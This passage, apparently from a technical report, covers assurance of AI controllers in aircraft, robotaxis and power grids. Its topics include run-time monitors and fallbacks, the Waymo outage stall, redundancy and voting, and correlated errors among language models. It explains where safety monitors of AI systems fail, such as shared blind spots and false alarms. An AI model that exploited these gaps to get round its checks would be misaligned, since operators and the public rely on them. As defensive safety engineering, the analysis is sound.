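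Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That count dates from about 2019, when more than 600 F-16s carried the system, so the total is probably higher now. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but the laboratory is one of the system's developers.

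These results are strong evidence for a monitor with a fallback, but the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than an AI. Its task was also easier than it would be in most AI applications, because mountains don't move and the terrain map does not depend on what the pilot sees.

There is less evidence for learned controllers. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer and colleagues (2020) put a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft inside an architecture based on F3269. Several different monitors checked the network, and the system stayed safe in the demonstration even when the network had defects. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) contains a hazard analysis for a planned flight test in which a network would control one of two aircraft in formation. The plan limited the test to daylight and to scenarios planned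 and simulated beforehand, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

Learned controllers flew practice dogfights in 2023 in the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported 21 test flights and said the safety pilots never had to intervene during the dogfights. By the 3/*p* rule, even 21 flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one flight in seven fails.

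### A safe following distance for cars

The best-known equivalent for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the carmakers' supplier Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another car starts from the distance to a wall and subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop:

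*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*ᵣ − *v*𝒻² ÷ 2*b*𝒻.

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than *b*𝒻. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then *d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap falls below this, the monitor overrides the planner and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again.

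The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Required gap | Gap in time at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 m | 2.0 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 57 m | 2.8 s |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 59 m | 2.9 s |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 13 m | 0.6 s |

A developer who assumes weak brakes and a slow response gets a large gap. Other drivers will cut into it, and each time the robotaxi has to brake again to restore the distance. Assuming equal braking gives a gap that suits busy traffic but may be too short on a wet road or with worn tyres. The industry standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions that developers should consider but does not set their values.

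A system can assume the worst case whenever an estimate is too uncertain. Fenn and colleagues discuss a proposal to do this with a neural network's estimate of tyre grip. The method fails if the network gives a wrong estimate with high confidence, which can happen when conditions differ from those in its training data.

### Checking a grid controller's commands

Grid companies can specify many of their limits exactly. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that prompts and training penalties cannot enforce hard limits such as line capacity, so a generative model's proposals need a separate check. A monitor for a grid controller can calculate the power flows a proposed command would produce and compare them with the limits. It can then simulate the loss of each major element in turn, as the N-1 criterion requires.

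In an invented example, a power station supplies a city over two parallel lines that can each carry 500 megawatts. One carries 280 megawatts and the other 190. The AI proposes to send another 100 megawatts from the station. The lines can handle this while both are in service, but if one fails, the other will have to carry all 570 megawatts, so the monitor rejects the command.

A safety filter can replace an unsafe command with the closest one that meets the limits, rather than simply reject it. Engineers call this projection. The filter chooses the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², where *u*₀ is the AI's proposal, subject to the limits on the intact network and after each single loss. In the example, it would allow an increase of 30 megawatts, which brings the total to 500. Other generators would have to supply the remaining 70 megawatts.

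The calculation grows quickly with the size of the network. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 100 million pairs of a failed line and another line that might overload, although software can screen out most of them. Fast versions of the calculation use simplified equations that ignore voltage. A command can pass this check and still push the voltage out of range, so the monitor needs a fuller calculation before it accepts commands that affect voltage.

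Two experiments suggest that the approach works in simulation. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) built projection into a neural network that controls solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. On a standard test network with 37 connection points, the controller met every voltage limit while learning to waste as little solar power as possible.

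In *Managing Power Grids Through Topology Actions*, Lehna and colleagues (2023) made controllers favour switching actions that would keep the grid stable after the loss of a line. They used a simulated grid from a competition run by the French grid operator RTE. This change and a rule for returning to the original layout raised the score of a controller with hand-written rules by 27%. A learned controller performed about as well as the rule-based one and needed less computing time. In both studies, the checks used a model close to the simulated grid, whereas a grid company's model of its real grid contains errors.

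A monitor that checks one command at a time can also miss problems that build up over several commands. For example, rapidly alternating commands can cause oscillation even when each one is within the limits. Engineers can limit how fast and how often a setting may change. If several controllers act at once, the monitor should check their commands together, because each may use the same spare capacity on a line.

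Engineers also have to plan for cases in which no command meets the limits. After two lines fail in a storm, every available action may leave some equipment overloaded. The filter then has no allowable command to substitute, and the fallback might have to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest.

### A monitor that shares the AI's blind spot

Every check a monitor makes relies on a description of the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a drone that must stay inside a fixed area can get this description without AI, because ordinary navigation equipment can track its position. A self-driving car's monitor may have to use the same learned perception as the planner. In that case, if perception misses a cyclist, a path through the cyclist will pass the RSS check.

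Smaller errors matter too. If perception places the car in front 45 metres away when it is really 35, the monitor in the earlier example accepts a gap that is 5 metres too short. Engineers can add a margin for such errors if they know how large the errors get. Fenn and colleagues examine a related method that enlarges the boxes a network draws around detected objects by enough that they would have covered every object detected in training. The method does not help with objects the network fails to detect, because they have no box to enlarge.

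Giving the monitor a separate sensor helps if that sensor fails under different conditions from the AI's sensors. Fenn and colleagues suggest an independent channel to detect conditions known to harm the neural network's performance, such as poor light. Critics object that the main system will surely have better sensors and perception, so a monitor with simpler equipment may miss things the AI would have seen. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are also neural networks, so they raise the same assurance problem as the AI they monitor.

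Developers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle on its own isolated track, which would not need sophisticated AI perception. A robotaxi company cannot isolate its vehicles this way and still offer rides across a city.

Grid monitors have an advantage because electrical measurements must obey physical laws. The power flowing into a substation has to match the power flowing out, so software can often spot a faulty meter. But it cannot correct every error. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the software that estimated the regional grid's state had the wrong status for a failed line. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the automatic updates back on. If an AI controller and its monitor had both used that software's estimates, the controller could have chosen the wrong action and the monitor could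 have allowed it.

### False alarms

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car's monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. Each car would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would do so about 360 times a day, and some of those stops would happen with another car close behind.

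Engineers therefore feel pressure to make monitors less sensitive. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the US safety board found that the software waited one second between detecting a hazard and braking hard, because Uber wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Both decisions made unnecessary braking less likely, but they removed protection that might have reduced the force of the collision.

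Emergency braking is not a complete fallback either. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of human-driver crashes with 37 categories, only some of which involve hitting something ahead. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat in rear-end situations but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. A very sensitive emergency brake can also distort normal driving, because the planner may have to reject a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the brake.

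### When a person has too little time

Control-room staff are a reasonable fallback for decisions that take minutes. If a controller proposes a new dispatch every five minutes, the monitor can reject a proposal and keep the existing dispatch program running while an operator investigates. North American rules give operators up to 30 minutes to correct even the most serious violations of operating limits.

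Other events leave an operator almost no time to take over from a failed controller. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation. A device that adjusts voltage or battery output within seconds therefore needs an automatic local fallback, such as a fixed rule that links output to measured voltage or frequency.

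Holding the last setting is a simple fallback, and it may be safe for a few minutes on a quiet night. In the evening, however, demand can rise by hundreds of megawatts while the AI's old commands remain in force. Engineers have to show how long each device can safely hold its setting and what takes over afterwards.

### The San Francisco stall

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes stop and ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo set up these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

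The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As the outage continued into the evening, remote staff received requests faster than they could answer them. Cars waited at intersections and in traffic lanes until Waymo suspended the service, which it resumed the next day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also affected cellular networks. The event that caused the requests therefore also threatened the link the cars needed to send them.

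In the fullest account of the effects, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The 1,500 may be a count of stalls rather than cars, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put Waymo's Bay Area fleet at just over 800. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

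The stall was a common-cause failure of the fallback. Remote help works well when cars need it at different times, but the power cut made many cars need it at once. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes of driving, and 40 staff can each answer two requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at one signal in ten, the staff can easily keep up. If they ask at one in four, about 160 cars will be waiting at any moment. At one in two, 480 cars will be waiting, for about six minutes each.

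The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in a post for Stanford CIS that the rules need a minimum standard for a safe stopped state, since pausing in a traffic lane can now pass as one. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A hazard assessment for a fleet should include many cars stopping at once as a separate failure condition, because a stop that can look safe for one car may not be safe for many. Engineers should also test the remote service under that load.

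Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quoted two specialists who wanted regulators to act. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman said companies should have to prove that their cars can cope with an earthquake.

Waymo changed its procedure so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that cars can then cross dark intersections without contacting remote staff. This should prevent the queue, but it also removes a human check and relies more on the car's perception and planning.

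Robotaxis jammed the city's streets again on the Fourth of July in 2026. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quoted a letter in which the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that Waymo recalled its cars in November for a software update, partly because they had trouble at intersections where a person directs traffic. During the December power cut, police directed traffic at some of the dark intersections, so a car that no longer asks for help in a power cut may have to follow an officer's hand signals by itself.

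## Adding redundant hardware and diverse models

Monitors and fallbacks run on computers that can fail, so aircraft builders install spares for every part whose loss would be dangerous, a practice called redundancy. The safety analysis lists the faults a system must survive, and Goodloe calls this list the fault model. An identical spare protects against the random faults on the list but not the design faults.

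### Standby units, pairs and votes

A standby unit takes over when the main unit fails. In a command-and-monitor pair, one computer drives the equipment while the other repeats the calculation, and the pair switches itself off if the results differ. In two-out-of-three voting, three computers do the same calculation and the equipment follows any two that agree. The table assumes that each unit has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in an hour and that units fail independently.

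| Arrangement | Effect of one failed unit | Chance per hour that the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | The function stops or goes wrong | 10⁻⁴ |
| Standby, every failure detected | The spare takes over | 10⁻⁸ |
| Standby, 99% of failures detected | The spare usually takes over | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Command-and-monitor pair | The pair switches off | 2 × 10⁻⁴ that it stops, at most 10⁻⁸ that it gives a wrong output |
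| Two-out-of-three vote | The other two outvote it | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Fenn and colleagues point out that a standby unit can take over only if the main unit detects its own failure and alerts the standby, and they know of little evidence that learned perception can do this. Aviation guidance allows developers to build the main unit to DAL A and the standby to DAL C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the main unit is an AI.

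A pair suits functions for which a wrong output is worse than none, such as an autopilot when a pilot can take over. A pair stops twice as often as a single unit, so a pair alone is a poor choice for steering a driverless car.

The Boeing 777 combines internal checks with a vote, as the Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh described in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996). Three identical computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Each contains three processors from different manufacturers, one of which issues commands while the other two check it. The computers then exchange their commands and use the middle value. If two computers command 4 and 4.1 degrees and a broken one commands 20, the surface moves 4.1 degrees. Pilots can also bypass all three computers with a switch.

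Boeing originally wanted separate teams to write different versions of the 777's flight software. Yeh later explained that the teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The processors therefore run programs compiled from the same source code, with a different compiler for each type of chip.

The Space Shuttle had five identical flight computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same program, written by IBM, and compared results. Each of the four drove its own channel in the actuators that moved the control surfaces, so three working computers could physically overpower a faulty one. The fifth ran a simpler program written by Rockwell, which the crew could engage with a button if the IBM program failed. No crew ever had to use it in flight.

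The fifth computer added a new way for the system to fail, which delayed the first launch in April 1981. About 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off, it could not synchronise with the other four, although all five were working, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. John Garman of NASA traced the problem to a timing error that had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started.

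### How a shared cause limits the gain

If each unit fails with probability *p*, a two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two units fail:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

With *p* at 10⁻⁴, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸, or about 3,300 times better than one unit. Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a software error. The chance of failure becomes roughly

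3[(1 − *β*)*p*]² + *βp*.

With *β* at 5%, the first term is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ and the second is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The vote is now only about 20 times better than a single unit, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth or fifth unit barely changes the result, because the second term does not depend on the number of units. The two terms are equal when shared causes account for only 0.03% of failures.

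The calculation also assumes that all three units work at the start of each hour. On a ten-hour flight without repairs, each unit has a 10⁻³ chance of failing, so the vote has a 3 × 10⁻⁶ chance of failing, or an average of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Hidden failures are more serious. If a car drives 500 hours without testing a spare brake controller, there is about a 5% chance that the spare has failed by the end.

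Aircraft analysts look for shared causes of failure in three ways. They inspect each area of the aircraft for redundant parts that sit too close together, consider outside events such as a burst tyre or a lightning strike, and search for common designs, suppliers and maintenance procedures. These methods transfer easily to cars and substations. For example, two steering controllers offer little protection if they share a fuse or sit in the same compartment and it can flood.

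### Silent errors in AI chips

The random faults that redundancy handles best also occur in AI hardware. The hardest to notice are silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting a problem. Some come from manufacturing defects or ageing, and others from particles that flip a stored bit.

Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google estimated in *Cores That Don't Count* (2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines miscalculated in this way. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics chips. That is about one per 3.5 million chip-hours, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per chip-hour. Meta could count only the errors it found, so the true rate may be higher. Car chips have different protections and workloads, so this rate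 does not apply to them directly.

The effect depends on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which would probably have little effect on a neural network's output. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the output. A flip in the network's stored weights affects every frame until the computer reloads the weights, rather than the single frame affected by a flip in a camera image.

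Engineers can protect the network's weights with error-correcting memory and regular checksums. They can also run the network on two chips and compare the results, or periodically test it on a stored image whose exact output they know. Comparing identical chips works well against random faults, which are very unlikely to hit both chips in the same way at the same moment. However, commercial graphics chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Developers must either fix the order or allow a small difference between the outputs.

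### Identical copies that failed together

The first Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off in June 1996. It carried two identical units that measured its position and motion, one active and one on standby. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that both units ran software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large.

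The standby unit shut down first, and the active one shut down for the same reason within 72 milliseconds. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, so the rocket swung its nozzles sharply and broke apart. The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had protected four of the seven numbers at risk but left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing time.

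The Ariane 5 inquiry board criticised the programme for considering only random hardware failures. Its engineers assumed that any unit reporting an error had broken, so switching it off and using the spare seemed reasonable. For AI, the closest equivalent is a car carrying two copies of a network that was trained in a different city. Both copies may fail on the same unfamiliar road sign.

A fault can also reach a backup when the system transfers a stalled program to it, as happened before the 2003 North American blackout. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout, the alarm program at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled at 2:14 p.m. The server hosting it failed at 2:41, and the system automatically transferred the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the server shortly after three o'clock but did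 not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two processes using the same data. A spare that started with fresh data might have avoided the stall. A test alarm sent every minute would at least have shown the operators that something was wrong. AI assistants that keep a history of earlier messages present a similar risk, because a spare that takes over can receive a corrupted history.

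### Separately written programs

One response to design faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer votes on the outputs. The approach relies on the teams making different mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by NASA, explains that the success of redundant hardware does not imply that they will, because parts usually wear out independently, while design mistakes may not be independent.

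John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The average failure rate was only 0.0007, and six versions never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

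The result angered supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students blamed what they called a casual programming process. In the Los Angeles group's own study, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened in their experiment. They also found no evidence that the Los Angeles study had tested independence. The NASA-led team, which included one of their critics, had tested it on 20 programs and rejected it.

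The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. The critics argued that a vote fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer, because otherwise the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that by this definition, a program that never produced an answer would be perfectly reliable. The critics' definition may suit a car that can stop safely when its versions disagree, but a grid controller has to give some command.

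Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but their results also support voting. Groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single versions. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been roughly 0.0000015. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the expected gain a vote delivers. If gain means the drop in failure rate, the 1986 programs achieved about 94% of the gain expected under independence. For a strict safety target, however, it matters more that the voted system failed more than 20 times as often as it would have if failures were independent.

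Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why even isolated teams tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. If a randomly chosen version fails on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*), the chance that two versions both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

(mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each version fails on one in ten of the rest. The average failure rate is 0.001, so independence would predict that two versions fail together once in a million inputs, but they would actually do so once in 10,000. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one method tends to work well on the inputs where the other fails.

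AI coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 such failures were expected. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that could contain them. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate these shared failures.

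Grouping the versions in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 per version to 131 per group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method, but one poor version caused more than half of all the single-version failures, and a vote easily removes one outlier. Because 27 versions never failed, 10,296 of the groups had at least two such versions. Of the other 7,000 groups, which had at least two faulty versions, only 22% never failed, and the worst failed on 419 inputs.

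### Separately trained models

Two copies of a network make the same mistakes on the same inputs unless the software adds randomness, and even that helps little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared repeated runs of models that interpret images and text. When two runs of a model both failed to follow a path through a picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

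*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes voting among networks with different designs, starting values or training data. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such networks still make many of the same errors.

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues. On one leaderboard with 71 language models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different developers and designs. Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that give the same correct answer are then marked wrong. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of the questions in the underlying test contain errors.

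A vote among many models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting provides no way to identify which model is right.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight design families on questions about images. The correlation between models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The paper estimates that the 17 models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On the largest test, a weighted vote scored 86.7%, barely above the best single model's 86.3%.

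Grid operators who average several forecasts face the same limit. If *n* forecasts have equal error variance *σ*² and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, their average has variance

*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *n*.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so averaging their forecasts helps much more. The models in the study answered forecasting questions in words, so a grid company should measure the correlation between the errors of its own load or battery forecasts.

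Models' errors overlap less on some tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between models in which problems they got right. A second model can therefore be worth adding, but engineers need to measure how often both models fail together on the inputs that matter.

### Different sensors

A second network that uses a different type of sensor receives information that the first network lacks. Darkness affects cameras but not lidar, which provides its own light. Radar works well in most weather but shows less detail. Fog can degrade cameras and lidar together, so two types of sensor may still fail from the same cause.

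In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same street scenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. The fourth column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both networks would miss if their misses were independent.

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
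|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Closer than 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

These rates come from research networks and include distant and partly hidden objects, so they do not show how often a robotaxi misses people. Both networks do worse on small, far or hidden objects, as the Eckhardt and Lee model would predict. At short range, adding the camera still reduces misses from 15.6% for lidar alone to 5.2%. The camera was particularly useful for small objects. It was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

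Different sensors can also hide each other's faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that software that merges camera, lidar and radar data can work around a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may then drive for weeks with less redundancy than its designers assumed. The paper also lists calibration and synchronisation errors, which can arise between healthy sensors. If the car is calibrated with the wrong angle between its camera and its lidar, the two will place the same pedestrian in different spots. The researchers' software adds 94 types of artificial fault to recorded data, so developers can test whether a car would detect them.

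### Comparing outputs that may both be right

Voting works best when all correct units give nearly the same number. The 777 can use the middle of three commands because correct commands differ only slightly. Even conventional programs can disagree near a limit. If a program must act above 1,000 metres, one version may calculate 999.9 and another 1,000.1, so only the second acts, although both calculations are acceptable. Ron and colleagues found errors of this kind where two equivalent ways of measuring an angle gave different results under the program's rounding rule.

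Learned components routinely disagree. Suppose three planners respond to a box in the road. One steers 5 degrees left, another steers 5 degrees right, and the third brakes in a straight line. All three plans may be safe, but a car that combines the middle steering command with the middle speed would go straight ahead, perhaps with little braking, and could hit the box. Similarly, two grid controllers could propose opening different lines to relieve an overload. Either action might work, but doing both could cut off a substation.

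With object detectors, the voter must first decide which detections refer to the same object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes the usual method, which divides the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. Two equal-sized boxes offset by a third of their width score 0.5. If a match requires a higher score, the voter counts two such boxes around one pedestrian as two pedestrians, each with a single vote.

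The voter then applies one of three rules. The figures below are for a hypothetical system of three detectors, each of which misses 10% of objects and reports a false object in 2% of scenes. The detectors' errors are independent, and their false objects all appear in the same place.

| Rule | Missed objects | Scenes with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any detection | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Require two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% |
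| Require all three | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Accepting a detection from any one detector protects pedestrians but causes more needless braking. Shared errors make the real results worse. Nagao and Machida show that a voting rule's accuracy cannot exceed the share of cases that at least one detector gets right, or fall below the share that all of them get right. For the camera and lidar networks that Cao and colleagues tested, a voting rule would therefore find between 37.8% and 68.8% of the objects. A network that combines the raw sensor data could exceed the upper limit, because two faint signals together may reveal an object that neither detector would report, but the two channels would no longer be separate.

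Engineers can avoid some of these problems by voting on measurements before they reach the AI. Or they can use a run-time monitor to check each plan against the safety limits, then carry out one complete plan. Both approaches are safer than mixing parts of several plans.

### What vehicles carry today

Robotaxi makers have copied much of aviation's hardware redundancy. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The car also has a second braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, and separate power sources for the critical driving systems. Independent collision-avoidance software watches the road ahead and behind. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

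This arrangement resembles the Shuttle's fifth computer more than a two-out-of-three vote, because the second computer has a simpler task than the first. It protects well against processor failure, but it may not help when the main computer is working normally and has misread the scene.

By contrast, the computer Tesla presented in 2019 had two identical chips that could each work out a driving plan, and the car would act if the plans agreed. This comparison can catch a chip fault, but not a gap in the training if both chips run the same networks. Tesla also relies mainly on cameras, so its sensors are less diverse than Waymo's.

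Driver-assistance systems usually need less backup hardware because the driver can still brake and steer. Mercedes-Benz had to add more for Drive Pilot, which lets drivers look away from the road in some motorway traffic. The company says the system has duplicate braking, steering and power supply because the car must keep control until the driver has had time to respond.

### What grids already have

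Grid companies have used redundancy for much longer than carmakers have. An important transmission line usually has two sets of protective relays, often from different manufacturers, with separate measuring circuits and connections to the circuit breaker. If the breaker does not open, another relay trips the breakers around it. Relays at more distant substations provide further backup after a deliberate delay.

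A backup relay makes a missed fault less likely but an unnecessary trip more likely. If either of two relays can open the breaker and each misses one fault in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million, provided they fail independently. If each also trips wrongly once in 100 years, the line will disconnect wrongly about once in 50 years. During the 2003 blackout, a backup relay on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio responded to heavy current and low voltage as though there were a short circuit and disconnected the line, which started the rapid spread of the blackout. A second AI controller with the power to disconnect equipment would involve the same trade-off.

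NERC standard EOP-008 requires the main North American grid operators to plan for the loss of their control centre, have backup functions running within two hours, and test the plan every year. A two-hour gap is acceptable because relays and power-station governors keep working without the control centre, but an AI that controls voltage would need a backup that takes over within seconds. If both centres run the same AI model, the backup centre protects against a fire or a failed server but not against an error in the model.

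## Controlling the training data and testing the learned behaviour

Engineers still have to assure the learned component itself, because a good component issues fewer dangerous commands for the monitor to catch. For conventional software they would follow DO-178C, which relies heavily on tracing code to requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests have run, but engineers can learn very little about a neural network from either check.

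### Why traceability and coverage break down

Software engineers trace each requirement down to the code that implements it, to show that nothing is missing, and each piece of code back up to a requirement, to expose code that might do something nobody asked for. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the lack of this mapping as a gap in the certification of learned systems. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a single weight may affect how a detector responds to children, cyclists and lamp posts. Reviewers therefore can't identify which weights implement "detect children" or which serve no requirement.

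Coverage fails for a different reason. In ordinary software, a branch that no test reaches means that a test is missing or the code has no purpose. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. The program that runs a typical network is a short set of loops that multiply inputs by weights, add the results and replace negative sums with zero, and a single image runs every line of it. Coverage would still be 100% if an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers, even though the network would then be useless.

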